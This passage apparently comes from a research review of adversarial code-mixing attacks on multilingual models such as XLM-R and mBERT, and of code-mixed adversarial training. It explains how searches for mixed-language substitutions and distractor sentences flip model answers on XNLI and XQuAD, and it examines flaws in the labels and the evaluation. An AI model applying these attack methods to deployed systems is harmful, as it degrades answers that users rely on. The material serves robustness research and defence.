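| No answer, one name changed | 41.0 | 24.8 | 36.8 | 38.8 | 41.5 |

The statement does the most damage when it is in the same language as the question. The strongest version cuts F1 by 86 per cent, from 52.1 to 7.5. The same type of statement in the passage's language leaves F1 at 24.8, even though it blends in better. Rosenthal and colleagues concluded that mBERT tends to choose answers in the language of the question. But a statement in that language is also almost a copy of the question, so the model may just be matching words.

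Among the three fixed languages, English is the most damaging when the statement contains a false answer, followed by German and then Chinese. Rosenthal and colleagues took this as a preference for English, the language of the training questions, and for languages similar to it. Translation may explain part of the difference, because the program writes its statements in English and any mistakes in translating them into German or Chinese could make them less convincing. The differences between the three languages are small when the statement contains no answer.

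Rosenthal's attack, which adds a misleading sentence to the passage, works without mixing languages. When the question, passage and added sentence were all in English, the strongest version lowered mBERT's F1 on MLQA from 80.4 to 11.8 and an English-only BERT model's from 69.2 to 29.2. The results are therefore mainly evidence that a misleading sentence can distract these models, and that its language affects how much. Bumblebee tests whether a model can understand a mixed-language question when the passage is unchanged, so a model could pass either test and fail the other.

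The added sentence must not be a believable answer, or the model would be right to choose it. Rosenthal and colleagues had two native English speakers look at 100 English passages, 80 with an added statement and 20 without. The annotators correctly identified the added sentence, or its absence, 95 per cent of the time without seeing the question and 99 per cent with it. The test covered only English, so it doesn't establish how easily readers would spot a machine-translated statement in Hindi or Arabic.

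### Errors in XNLI's labels

All the XNLI scores depend on the official labels, which are less reliable than they appear. Artetxe and colleagues inspected the data and found that the official label is the one the hypothesis's writer intended, whatever the four people who checked the pair chose, although it is supposed to be the majority vote of all five. For 7 per cent of pairs, no label received three of the five votes, and these pairs are still in the dataset.

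The French relabelling by Conneau and colleagues was reassuring, but two later groups that ran similar checks in other languages found larger gaps. The table shows how often the new labels matched the official ones.

| Source | English (%) | Translation (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conneau and colleagues | 85 | French: 83 | 2 |
| *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* (2024) | 90.5 | Hindi: 66.5 | 24 |
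| The same | 90.5 | Urdu: 60 | 30.5 |
| *Myanmar XNLI* | 71.25 | Burmese: 63.25 | 8 |

The English figures range from 71 to 91 per cent, so they depend heavily on who does the labelling. The gap between English and the translation is more informative, because each group used the same procedure for both. The gap for Hindi and Urdu is so large that many translations must have changed the relation between the two sentences.

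The 2024 annotators also labelled 200 pairs that Google Translate had translated from English. Their labels matched the official ones for 80 per cent of these in Hindi and 71 per cent in Urdu, well above the figures for XNLI's professional translations. Both attacks rely on the professional translations because Tan and Joty expected them to preserve meaning better than machine translations, but machine translations may preserve it better in Hindi and Urdu.

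Machine translation can also introduce errors. *XNLIeu* (2024), a Basque version of XNLI, compares machine translations with versions corrected by professional translators. In one case, "No, I live off campus" had become the Basque for "I don't live off campus". The most common errors turned an entailment or a contradiction into a neutral pair. Similar errors could affect the eighteen machine-translated languages of XNLI-31, though Basque isn't one of them.

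These flaws are too small to explain the main results. Even if one English label in seven were wrong, the fall of about 80 points under Bumblebee would be far larger. Translation into French hardly changed the labels in Conneau's sample, yet with French as the only embedded language, XLM-R base still fell from about 84 per cent in English to 49.00, almost the same as with Hindi (48.62). Individual mistranslations probably contribute, though, since the search selects for whatever makes the model fail.

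### Side effects of translating the sentences separately

Correct translations can also distort the scores. XNLI's translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately, so the two sentences of a translated pair tend to share fewer words than the two sentences of the English original. Artetxe and colleagues found that this affects models trained on English, which tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. Entailment is the correct label for 33.3 per cent of pairs. XLM-R large predicted it for 32.4 per cent of the English pairs but 27.0 per cent of the translated ones, and it labelled too many of the translated pairs neutral.

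Artetxe and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the training data. They fine-tuned XLM-R large on the original English pairs machine-translated into Finnish, which isn't an XNLI language. The program had translated each premise and hypothesis separately, as XNLI's translators had. Average accuracy on XNLI's development set rose from 81.0 to 83.4 per cent, although the number of training examples was the same. They also collected a new test set that native speakers had written in Spanish. On this set, the Finnish training data brought no clear gain (81.1 per cent, against 81.0), but it did help after translators had put the same pairs into English. The improvement therefore came from making the training data resemble translated text.

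Part of the gap between English and the other languages on XNLI therefore comes from how the dataset was made. Averaged clean accuracy understates how well the models handle those languages, which is another reason to use English as the baseline for measuring the attacks. Church repeated the criticism in 2025 as an example of how researchers overlook the distortions that translation introduces.

In the English MNLI collection, whose procedure XNLI follows, a model that sees only one of the two sentences can reach 53 per cent accuracy, well above the 33 per cent expected from guessing, because the writers left clues. Words such as "no", "not" and "never" are common in contradictions, and Conneau and colleagues found that a translation of at least one of them was among the two strongest clues for contradiction in every XNLI language. A high clean score in English therefore reflects some use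 of these clues as well as real inference. An attack that replaces "never" with a Chinese phrase may remove a clue that the model relied on, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model understood the English sentence but not the mixture.

Separate translation affects XQuAD less because its translators translated each question together with its passage. When Artetxe and colleagues repeated their experiment on XQuAD, the best alternative training data raised XLM-R large's average F1 only from 79.0 to 79.5, and they considered the result inconclusive.

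## Checking that the mixed sentences keep their meaning and resemble real speech

Tan and Joty count an answer as wrong when it differs from the label of the original English pair, which is fair only if that label is still correct for the mixed pair. The three things to check are whether the label still holds, whether a reader who knows the languages can understand the sentence, and whether anyone would say it. A sentence can pass one of these checks and fail another. When Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, had native speakers rate mixed questions, one group of French–English questions scored 4.89 out of 5 for accuracy but 1.09 for naturalness.

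The most important check when judging an attack is whether the original label is still correct, since a model that changes its answer because the meaning has changed has not made a mistake. A wrong answer to a clear sentence is still a mistake, even if the sentence is unnatural.

### A real failure and a doubtful one

XLM-R changed its answer from contradiction to entailment in two of Tan and Joty's printed examples, so they look the same in the results. In one of them, the aircraft pair, the Russian opening lacks a preposition ("общем" instead of "в общем", roughly "well" or "in short"), but the Chinese phrase keeps the negation. The two sentences therefore still contradict each other, and XLM-R was wrong.

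The other pair has the premise "The girl that can help me is all the way across town" and the hypothesis "There is no one who can help me". In the mixed hypothesis, the Arabic printed for "There is no" is يوجد, which means "there is", rather than the negative لا يوجد. Without لا, the hypothesis means that someone can help, which follows from the premise. XLM-R's new answer would then be correct, and the attack would have been counted as a success even though the model made no mistake.

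The missing word may be a typesetting accident, since Tan and Joty mention that they couldn't print Thai and Hindi characters in another table. But the word could also be missing because alignment failed to link "no" to لا. The search would then tend to select the sentence without the negation, because removing a negation is a very effective way to change a model's answer.

Mixed sentences that change the correct label can inflate an attack's success rate. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 pairs correctly before an attack and 8 afterwards, for a success rate of 90 per cent. Bilingual readers then find that the original label is no longer correct for 18 of the 72 pairs the model now gets wrong. That leaves 54 real errors, or 67.5 per cent of the 80. The true success rate lies somewhere between 67.5 and 90 per cent, because the search might have found a valid mixture for some of the 18 pairs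 if it had rejected the invalid one.

Changed labels are unlikely to explain the whole result for XLM-R large. Its accuracy falls from about 89 per cent in English to about 8 per cent under Bumblebee. Even if half of that loss came from changed labels, accuracy would still be at most about 49 per cent. The attack clearly works, but we don't know how much the 8 per cent figure would rise after a human check of the labels.

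### Errors from alignment and translation

The link between "the" and the Chinese 的 is usually harmless, because a sentence rarely depends on its articles, but it could occasionally change who does what. "He gave the teacher the book" could become "He gave the teacher 的 book", which a Chinese reader would take to mean he gave away the teacher's book. The hypothesis "The teacher received a book" follows from the original sentence but not from the mixed one.

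Correct alignment doesn't help if the translation is wrong. In one of Tan and Joty's samples, the premise describes a government fund that gives up interest on its Treasury securities when it lends money, and receives interest from the borrower instead. The hypothesis is "The lending fund doesn't get all the interest in some cases". In Bumblebee's Vietnamese version, "the interest" becomes "sự quan tâm", which means attention or concern. The word for interest on money is "lãi", which appears in the mixed premise. The aligner probably linked the right words, but the translator worked on the hypothesis without the premise and chose the wrong sense.

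The original hypothesis seems to follow from the premise, but the claim that the fund doesn't get all the attention doesn't follow, so the correct label has probably changed from entailment to neutral. PolyGloss's translation filter couldn't prevent this error either, because the wrong word occurs in the reference translation. Tan and Joty don't give the model's answer for this pair, so the example may not have counted as a successful attack.

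### How bilinguals mixed the same sentences

This sample comes from a table in which Tan and Joty compare Bumblebee's output with mixtures by bilingual volunteers. It covers three English pairs in French, Hindi, Chinese and Vietnamese. The French labels appear to be the wrong way round. One supposedly automatic sentence contains the English words "maybe" and "differently", neither of which occurs in the original, and Bumblebee can't add English words. With the French labels reversed, some of the contrasts are:

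| English | Volunteer | Bumblebee |
|---|---|---|
| Everything I say is true (Chinese) | 我说的都是truth | 我说的一切 true |
| Everything I say is true (French) | Tout ce que je dis is true | Tout ce que je true |
| When that occurs (Vietnamese) | Khi điều ấy xảy ra | Khi đó occurs |
| Americans should also consider how to do it (Hindi) | Americans ko yeh bhi sochna hai ki kaise karna hai | amerikiyon chahiye ki also vichar kese to karna it |

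Bumblebee's Chinese sentence is clear even though it has lost "is", because 我说的一切 is a complete phrase meaning "everything I say". Its French sentence has lost both "is" and "dis" ("say"), leaving something like "everything that I true", so a reader can guess the intended meaning only by knowing the original sentence.

The Hindi sentence is barely readable, and nobody would say it. It lacks "ko", which Hindi needs here to mark the person who should do something, and it separates "vichar" ("thought") from the verb that would turn it into "consider". But the rest of the premise, about organising the government differently, is still in English, as is the whole hypothesis, so the label is probably still correct.

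The volunteers also mixed languages in ways that Bumblebee can't. The Chinese volunteer used Chinese grammar throughout, kept English nouns such as "government" and "lending fund", and even added a Chinese particle to an English verb in "consider下". Bumblebee can't generate these sentences because it always starts from English grammar. The French sentences mostly use French grammar, with English financial terms inserted. The Hindi and Vietnamese volunteers more often switched between whole phrases or clauses.

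These samples are too few to estimate how often Bumblebee's output is damaged. The volunteers worked only from the English sentences, so some differences in wording are natural. They also didn't rate Bumblebee's versions.

### How to test whether the labels survive

Tan and Joty report no human test of whether either attack preserves labels. They inspected examples and acknowledge that Bumblebee can't guarantee that a sentence keeps its meaning, because its aligner relies on statistics.

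A study of satire provides a useful model for such a test. Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, mixed Romanian news sentences with English, German, French or Italian. Four annotators who knew the languages then reviewed 715 of the mixed sentences. They answered five questions about each:

- Is the sentence still satirical, or still factual?
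- Is the inserted text grammatical?
- Does the sentence keep its original meaning?
- Are the switches between languages plausible?
- Should the sentence be kept?

The annotators first practised on a small shared set, then worked in batches of about 40 and discussed their disagreements. They kept 391 of the 715 sentences (55 per cent). Among the rejected sentences, 64 per cent had implausible switches, 34 per cent had grammatical errors, and 27 per cent had lost meaning. About 26 of them, or 8 per cent, had lost their label, so unnatural sentences usually kept their label in this study.

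An inference test would probably find more changed labels than the satire test, because a single "no" can turn a contradiction into an entailment, while one word seldom determines whether a sentence is satirical. The programs that produced the satire sentences also weren't designed to fool a model, whereas Bumblebee's search selects whatever changes the model's answer.

For Bumblebee, I would limit the test to mixtures of English and one other language, so that ordinary bilinguals can read them. Each test pair would have three versions: the original English, a random mixture, and a successful attack. Annotators would label each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and no one would see two versions of the same pair.

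Annotators who check the mixed sentences shouldn't know the official label, the model's answer or how the sentences were mixed. Smădu's annotators saw the original label, which may have made them more likely to agree that it still applied. Winata's raters didn't know which method had produced each sentence.

The annotators should first choose a label, then rate how understandable and natural the sentence is, and then compare it with the English original. The main result would be the survival rate, which is the share of pairs whose official label they recover in both the English and the mixed versions. The English version is necessary because people dispute about one in seven XNLI labels even without mixing. With 400 pairs, a survival rate of 80 per cent would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The experimenter could then recalculate accuracy under attack using only the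 surviving pairs.

Raw agreement between annotators can be misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. Smădu's annotators agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether the label had survived, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.18. On whether the meaning had survived, raw agreement was lower (76.5 per cent) but alpha was much higher (0.61). A report on label preservation should give both raw agreement and alpha.

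Sentences that mix many languages need another method, since almost nobody can read English, Russian, Swahili and Chinese. Speakers of each language could translate the inserted phrases back into English without seeing the original, and an English reader could label the result. This would catch a lost negation or a wrong sense of "interest", but it wouldn't measure whether anyone could understand the mixed sentence.

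### Measuring how mixed a sentence is

Researchers often describe mixed text with two automatic measures. As Winata and colleagues define them, the Code-Mixing Index (CMI) and the switch-point fraction (SPF) of a sentence are:

CMI = (N − t + P) / N

SPF = P / (N − 1)

N is the number of tokens (words or characters), t is the number of tokens in the most frequent language, and P is the number of times the language changes between neighbouring tokens. CMI rises with both the share of tokens in other languages and the number of switches. SPF is the share of token boundaries where the language switches.

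Take Tan and Joty's illustration, "我不知道 what aku supposed to use it for". Winata and colleagues split Chinese into single characters, which gives four Chinese tokens, one Indonesian and six English, leaving out the full stop. The language changes three times: before "what", before "aku" and after "aku". CMI is therefore (11 − 6 + 3) / 11, or 0.73, and SPF is 3 / 10, or 0.30. Other ways of splitting the Chinese give different results:

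| Chinese tokens | N | CMI | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four characters | 11 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Three words (我, 不, 知道) | 10 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| One phrase | 8 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

For the same sentence, CMI falls and SPF rises as the tokens get longer. Scores are comparable only if researchers split the text in the same way and use the same formula. Winata's four methods of generating text had average CMIs between 0.32 and 0.60 for Chinese–English questions, so this sentence is more heavily mixed than the average for any of those methods.

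Neither measure detects a change of meaning. Replacing 我不知道 ("I don't know") with 我都知道 ("I know it all") leaves both scores unchanged. So does replacing the Indonesian "aku" with the Chinese 我, because neither measure accounts for how many languages are involved.

CMI and SPF are also poor guides to naturalness. The volunteer's 我说的都是truth and Bumblebee's 我说的一切 true each have five Chinese characters, one English word and one switch, so both have a CMI of 0.33 and an SPF of 0.20. But only the volunteer's sentence has a main verb, 是 ("is"). In Winata's Spanish data, naturalness depended on whether each clause followed the grammar of one language, not on how much mixing it contained.

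### Is accuracy under attack a lower bound?

The volunteers' sentences are also a problem for Tan and Joty's proposal that accuracy under attack gives a lower bound for real code-mixed text. The bound covers only sentences that the search can produce, so it excludes those that combine Chinese grammar with English nouns, or English verbs with Chinese particles. XLM-R base did much worse under attack when the Hindi was in Latin letters, so its score with Devanagari is not a safe lower bound for people who use Latin letters. The greedy search can also miss errors that a wider beam would find.

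Invalid candidates can only lower accuracy under attack, so the lower bound stays true but becomes less informative. An attacker who could replace sentences with unrelated text might reduce any model's accuracy to zero, which we already know is a lower bound because accuracy can't be negative.

For XLM-R large, a bound of 8 per cent is almost certainly true but has little practical use. The gaps would matter more for a model that scored 60 per cent under attack, because a developer might take that score as a guarantee for real users. Even a perfect search would cover only mixed versions of XNLI pairs, not messages with different topics, slang or spelling.

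Tan and Joty also make the weaker claim that a model with higher accuracy under attack should do better on real mixed text. This is more plausible, and researchers could test it by comparing how several models rank under attack and on real mixed text.

### Synthetic and human-checked text

Smădu and colleagues compared how well language models detect satire in automatically mixed text and in the 391 sentences that their annotators had kept. The table shows macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for satirical and factual sentences) for models without task-specific training. It also includes scores on the original Romanian, for the full test set and for the 50 sentences that the checked mixtures came from.

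| Model | Full set, Romanian | Full set, mixed | 50 sources, Romanian | Checked mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.9 | 37.0 | 39.5 | 36.1 |
| RoLlama 3.1 8B | 61.6 | 52.6 | 56.9 | 54.8 |
| RoGemma 2 9B | 60.3 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 67.0 | 63.7 | 51.9 | 58.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2 | 68.1 | 63.1 | 61.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.1 | 67.0 | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3 | 69.5 | 60.1 | 59.6 |

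The three weaker models score within 2.2 points of their full mixed-set results on the human-approved mixtures, while the four stronger ones score 5.5 to 9.9 points lower. If human-approved text is harder for good models, scores on unfiltered synthetic text could be too optimistic. Smădu and colleagues suggest that the stronger models partly overreact to patterns in the synthetic text.

The Romanian scores suggest a simpler explanation, that the 50 source sentences were already hard before mixing. GPT-5 mini scores 60.1 on them in plain Romanian and 59.6 on the checked mixtures, so mixing hardly affects it. Gemma 4 26B even does better on the mixtures. Only GPT-6 Luna does much worse, dropping 5.8 points. These comparisons are rough because there are only 50 sentences and the annotators' choices lowered the share of satirical text from 74 to 56 per cent. Comparing the kept and rejected mixtures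 of the same source sentences would be a better test of whether natural mixing is harder.

The differences between the mixing methods are more relevant to the attacks. Random replacement, which translated about half the words individually, lowered the models' scores by 9 points on average, and the annotators accepted fewer than one in five of its sentences. Translating complete grammatical phrases usually lowered scores by less than 3 points, and the annotators accepted most of the results. Random replacement also changed more words, so unnaturalness may not be the only cause of the larger drop. Still, if awkward mixtures tend to do more damage, a search for the most damaging mixture will tend to select awkward ones.

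This is only indirect evidence about inference. Detecting satire requires judging one sentence rather than the relation between two. The study also used Romanian grammar with four European languages, and it tested large language models rather than encoders fine-tuned on English pairs. The checked sentences are still synthetic, since the annotators selected them from a program's output.

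## Finding the cause and training models to withstand the attack

Tan and Joty suspect that the models give wrong answers because they rely on matching words instead of meanings. If a premise and a hypothesis share many words, a model can often predict "entailment" correctly from the overlap alone. Translating some of the words into Chinese or Swahili removes those matches. To discourage this shortcut, Tan and Joty fine-tuned XLM-R base on sentences that mix languages. Its accuracy under attack rose from 3.53 to 12.63 per cent, which is still low.

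### Matching words between the two sentences

English models are known to take this shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) tests for it with HANS, a collection of English sentence pairs with misleading word matches. For example, "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" doesn't entail "The presidents saw the tourists", although the first sentence contains every word of the second. BERT labelled only 8 per cent of pairs of this kind correctly, even after training on most of the other kinds in HANS. Guessing would score 50 per cent, because HANS has only two labels.

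*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) measures word overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the shorter text. By this measure, the premise "We didn't know where they were going" and the hypothesis "We didn't know where the people were traveling to", one of Tan and Joty's printed examples, have an overlap of 5/7. After Bumblebee changed the end of the hypothesis to "les gens allaient", the overlap fell to 4/7 and XLM-R changed its answer from entailment to neutral. One would expect this change from a model that matches words.

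The other two examples, the aircraft pair and the pair about the girl across town, fit less well. Their overlap doesn't fall, because mixing also shortened the hypothesis, and XLM-R changed its answer from contradiction to entailment in both. A model that has lost word matches should become less likely to answer "entailment", yet Tan and Joty cite such changes as support for their explanation. The loss of an English negation, a known clue for contradiction, is a likelier reason for the change in both pairs. In the pair about the girl, the original label may also no longer be correct.

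In question answering, the corresponding shortcut is to look for the part of the passage that shares the most words with the question. Tan and Joty point to an earlier finding that models trained on SQuAD-style data do this. Bumblebee leaves the XQuAD passage in English, so most of the question words it replaces no longer have a match there. The fall in F1 is consistent with models using this shortcut, but a model that couldn't understand the mixed question would also do worse.

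### Putting the two sentences in different languages

A better test is to put the premise in one language and the hypothesis in another, which removes the matches without mixing languages inside a sentence. K, Wang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, using versions of BERT that they had pretrained on only two languages.

One of the two languages was "Fake-English", English with every character swapped for a different one. It has the grammar and word frequencies of English but shares no characters with Spanish, Hindi or Russian, so even names and numbers don't match. K and colleagues fine-tuned each model on Fake-English inference pairs and tested it on four combinations. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

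| Other language | Both sentences in Fake-English | Both in the other language | Only the hypothesis in the other language | Only the premise in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 78.5 | 70.9 | 57.9 | 61.1 |
| Hindi | 79.3 | 59.6 | 45.7 | 55.6 |
| Russian | 79.0 | 65.7 | 51.1 | 57.9 |

The model scores about ten points higher when both sentences are in Spanish than when one is in Fake-English, the language it was fine-tuned on. The same is true of Russian and, less strongly, of Hindi. If the model's trouble were with Spanish itself, it should do worst when both sentences are in Spanish. Word matching explains the result well, because a model can match Spanish words with Spanish words without understanding them.

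K and colleagues called word matching only "one of the possible explanations". Another is that the models never had to compare sentences in two languages during pretraining or fine-tuning. The models also do worse when the hypothesis changes language than when the premise does. Simple matching doesn't explain this, since the two sentences share no words in either case. Hypotheses in the inference data contain clues to the label, and perhaps the models recognise these clues best in the language used for fine-tuning.

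In the same study, replacing real English with Fake-English in pretraining and fine-tuning lowered accuracy on Spanish, Hindi and Russian pairs by only 0.5 to 1.4 points. Shared vocabulary between two languages therefore contributes little to cross-lingual transfer. This effect is separate from word matching between a premise and a hypothesis, which a model can depend on within each language.

Tan and Joty repeated the test on XLM-R base with real languages, putting the premise and hypothesis of each XNLI pair in different, randomly chosen languages. The accuracy of the model fine-tuned only on English fell from 74.06 to 66.09 per cent. This supports the explanation but also suggests that matching accounts for only part of the damage. The model still labels about two pairs in three correctly when nearly all the shared words are gone, whereas Bumblebee reduces accuracy to 3.53 per cent while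 leaving many English words in place.

Most of that difference is due to Bumblebee's search. Random mixing is therefore a fairer comparison, and it lowered the same model's accuracy to 65.19 per cent, 9 points below the average clean score and about 20 below the English one. Random mixing removes only some of the matches but does at least as much harm as removing nearly all of them, so mixing languages within a sentence probably causes problems of its own.

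### What else could cause the errors

Several causes could contribute to a model's errors on code-mixed examples. The input may be unfamiliar, because a model fine-tuned on English has seen few sentences that change language halfway. The attack may also break the word order, and mBERT appears to be especially sensitive to this. The model may represent the inserted language poorly, or the attack may have changed the meaning.

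A simple experiment could separate the effect of broken word matches from other causes. It would replace the same English words in both sentences in two ways. In one version, a word that occurs in both sentences would get the same foreign replacement in each, which preserves the match. In the other, the two replacements would come from different languages. If broken matches are the main cause, the first version should do little harm. If both versions did similar harm, the language mixing itself would be the more likely cause.

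Artetxe and colleagues show that changing the training data can weaken such shortcuts. They tested XLM-R large on English pairs designed to mislead models that rely on word overlap or on negation words. The model scored 67.3 per cent on the overlap pairs and 61.2 on the negation pairs after fine-tuning on the original English data, and 77.8 and 68.5 after fine-tuning on a Finnish machine translation of the same data. The translation system had translated premises and hypotheses separately, so the same English word could become two different Finnish ones, which made matching words between them less useful.

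However, accuracy fell from 78.4 to 64.3 per cent on pairs that test whether a model recognises antonyms. Translation probably blurred some of the contrasts the model needed to learn, and mixed training data made from translations could have the same problem.

### How code-mixed adversarial training works

In standard adversarial training, the experimenter runs the attack on the training examples and adds the resulting sentences to the training data. Bumblebee takes 60 to 90 minutes to attack the XNLI test set on eight GPUs, and the MNLI training set has 78 times as many pairs, so one pass would take roughly three to five days. The sentences would also become outdated as the model learned.

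Code-mixed adversarial training, or CAT, replaces the search with random sampling. Tan and Joty first count how often each language supplied a replacement in the successful attacks on the ordinary model. The share of language i is:

f_i = l_i / (l_1 + l_2 + … + l_m)

Here l_i is the number of replacements from language i, and m is the number of embedded languages. If 150 of 1,000 replacements were Swahili, for example, the program would choose Swahili 15 per cent of the time. It then does the following for each training pair:

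1. It samples two languages for the premise and two for the hypothesis, according to these shares.
2. It takes a translation of each sentence into its two languages.
3. It aligns the translations with the English and extracts matching phrases, as Bumblebee does.
4. It goes through the English phrases and replaces each with a probability of 0.5.
5. It repeats step 4 until it has nine mixed versions of the pair.

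The training set keeps the original pair, so it has ten versions of every example, and the model trains on each one once. One CAT example is "Not much has sich innerhalb des Jahrzehnts verändert", where the German means "changed within the decade". Another, "because a lot trong số họ are are similar", repeats "are", so the training data contain some of the same flaws as the attacks.

This procedure creates nine random versions of each of 392,702 pairs without checking whether the mixed sentences fool the model. Tan and Joty rely on variety, which should make some versions hard for the model.

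### The same number of steps, but not the same cost

Tan and Joty emphasise that CAT takes no more training steps than ordinary fine-tuning. A step is one update of the model, here on a batch of 64 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through 392,702 pairs ten times, which takes 392,702 × 10 / 64, or about 61,000 steps. CAT takes the same number because it has ten times as many examples but goes through them only once. The model trains on nine mixed versions of each pair instead of nine repetitions in English.

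This leaves out the work of preparing the data. With two sentences per pair and two languages per sentence, it requires about 1.6 million alignments, eleven times as many as Bumblebee needs for the whole XNLI test set. Tan and Joty call alignment the most demanding step. They could use existing machine translations of the training set into all fourteen languages, but for another task or language, someone would have to translate the training data as well.

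CAT also needs a completed attack on an ordinary model to calculate the language shares. A developer could avoid this by choosing all languages equally often, though Tan and Joty don't report how well that works. Their shares appear to come from attacks on the test set, which experimenters normally keep out of training. Only fourteen proportions pass from the test set into training, so this probably makes little difference to the scores.

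### Old adversarial sentences and new ones

Tan and Joty compared four ways of training XLM-R base:

- English only is the ordinary cross-lingual transfer model from the earlier experiments.
- Translate-train uses the English examples and their full translations into the languages sampled for CAT, without mixing them.
- DANN, a domain-adversarial neural network, has an extra output layer that learns to identify the language of a sentence. Training adjusts the encoder to make this harder, so that its vectors carry less information about the language.
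- CAT uses the mixed sentences.

The next table shows accuracy in per cent. Bumblebee created the old adversarial sentences to attack the English-only model. For the fresh attack, it searched again on each model, using all fourteen embedded languages.

| Training | Clean | Premise and hypothesis in different languages | Old adversarial sentences | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 74.06 | 66.09 | 3.53 | 3.53 |
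| Translate-train | 77.25 | 72.01 | 29.44 | 7.04 |
| DANN | 51.86 | 35.10 | 33.45 | 6.54 |
| CAT | 77.10 | 75.46 | 50.21 | 12.63 |

CAT raises accuracy on the old adversarial sentences from 3.53 to 50.21 per cent, but accuracy falls to 12.63 per cent when Bumblebee attacks the CAT model itself. That is about 633 correct answers out of 5,010, compared with 177 for the English-only model and 353 for translate-train. CAT is the best of the four, but the attack still removes 84 per cent of its clean accuracy.

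The old sentences are a poor test of a defence because Bumblebee selected them to exploit another model's weaknesses. Random guessing would score about 33 per cent on them, more than nine times the English-only model's score. DANN scores 33.45 per cent, so its apparent improvement only brings it to about the level of guessing. Anyone who claims that a model can withstand an attack should therefore run the attack again on that model, as a real attacker would.

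Even the fresh score may overstate the model's robustness. Bumblebee uses greedy search, so a wider beam might find more errors. CAT's training sentences also come from the same kind of alignment and phrase extraction as the attack, so the model may have learned to handle that particular kind of mixture. Tan and Joty did not report PolyGloss attacks on the CAT model or attacks with Hindi in Latin letters. These tests would show whether the protection extends to other kinds of mixing.

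CAT also loses only 1.6 points when the premise and hypothesis are in different languages, while translate-train loses 5.2 and the English-only model 8. Tan and Joty conclude that the other two models probably rely heavily on word overlap and that CAT may use deeper features that don't depend on the language. CAT certainly depends less on shared words. However, it was trained on pairs whose two sentences drew on different languages, and the other two apparently were not, so familiarity could explain part of the result.

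Another useful baseline would be a model trained on complete translations, with the premise in one language and the hypothesis in another. If it did as well as CAT under attack, removing the matches would be enough, and aligning phrases would be unnecessary. If CAT still did better, mixing languages within sentences must also help.

CAT does not lower clean accuracy, whereas Tan and Joty note that adversarial training did in earlier work. The clean score rises by three points, but translate-train gains just as much, so mixing languages has little to do with the increase. Much of it may not come from seeing other languages at all. When Artetxe and colleagues translated the English training data into Finnish and back, XLM-R large gained 2.2 points on XNLI despite being fine-tuned only on English. XNLI's test sets are translations, and training on translated text improves a model's accuracy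 on them. The clean score is also an average over fifteen languages, so accuracy in English could have fallen slightly.

Tan and Joty give one score per method, and models with similar scores on ordinary tests can rely on shortcuts to very different degrees. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that accuracy on misleading word-overlap pairs in HANS ranged from 5 to 55 per cent across such models. CAT's lead over the English-only model is large and appears in every test, so it is unlikely to be chance. The half-point difference between translate-train and DANN under the fresh attack means very little.

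### Languages missing from the task training

CAT might protect a model only against attacks that use the fourteen languages in its training data. To check this, Tan and Joty attacked the models with Filipino and Indonesian, which are not among the XNLI languages and belong to a different family, Austronesian. XLM-R was pretrained on both, but none of the task training included them. These are the accuracies in per cent, along with results for languages used in CAT.

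| Training | Swahili (seen) | Hindi and Urdu (seen) | Filipino (unseen) | Indonesian and Filipino (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 38.54 | 29.12 | 36.96 | 24.83 |
| Translate-train | 50.53 | 40.63 | 44.37 | 33.23 |
| DANN | 16.02 | 17.52 | 12.05 | 7.06 |
| CAT | 58.58 | 48.20 | 49.14 | 38.16 |

CAT improves on the English-only model by 19 to 20 points with the seen languages and by 12 to 13 with the unseen ones. Roughly two thirds of the gain therefore carries over to unseen languages, although the comparison is approximate because the languages differ in other ways. CAT seems to teach the model about mixed input in general as well as about particular languages. Translate-train also helps with the unseen languages and achieves more than half of CAT's gain, so full translations are a reasonable alternative for someone without a good aligner.

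The scores in this table are also closer to what a developer might face in practice, because an attacker who has to write for Swahili–English bilinguals can't use thirteen other languages. Against that attacker, the CAT model still classifies more than half of the pairs correctly.

### Random words from a dictionary

Qin and colleagues had already trained models on code-mixed sentences in 2020 with CoSDA-ML, which needs only bilingual dictionaries, not a translation system or word alignment. For each batch, the program randomly chooses some of the English sentences, some of the words in each, and a language for each word. It then replaces each chosen word with any translation the dictionary lists, without checking that the sense is right.

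Although this allows wrong words, average accuracy on XNLI rose from 66.3 to 69.7 per cent for mBERT and from 72.4 to 75.3 per cent for XLM, an older model than XLM-R. Accuracy improved in every language, including English. For mBERT, the smallest gain was 0.6 points in Swahili, while Hindi gained 5.5 points and Urdu 4.3. The average gains are similar to CAT's three-point gain on clean data, but the models differ, so the results don't show which method is better. Qin and colleagues tested how well their method transfers between languages, but not whether it withstands a search for the worst mixture.

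CoSDA-ML may also benefit from the way XNLI was made. CoSDA-ML replaces words in the premise and hypothesis independently, which reduces the overlap between them, much as translating them separately did in XNLI. A model trained this way would be better prepared for XNLI's translated pairs even if it had learned little about the other languages.

Qin and colleagues found that mBERT did better when trained on new mixtures in every batch than on one fixed set. On Spanish requests to a digital assistant, its F1 score for picking out details such as times and places was 80.4 with new mixtures and 75.2 with fixed ones. CAT prepares its sentences in advance but uses each only once, so it should get much the same benefit.

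Word-by-word replacement also has a practical advantage for tasks that label every word, such as marking names. *Consistency Regularization for Cross-Lingual Fine-Tuning* (2021) points out that these labels may be unavailable after a machine translates the whole sentence. Its method uses both CoSDA-ML's word substitutions and machine translations.

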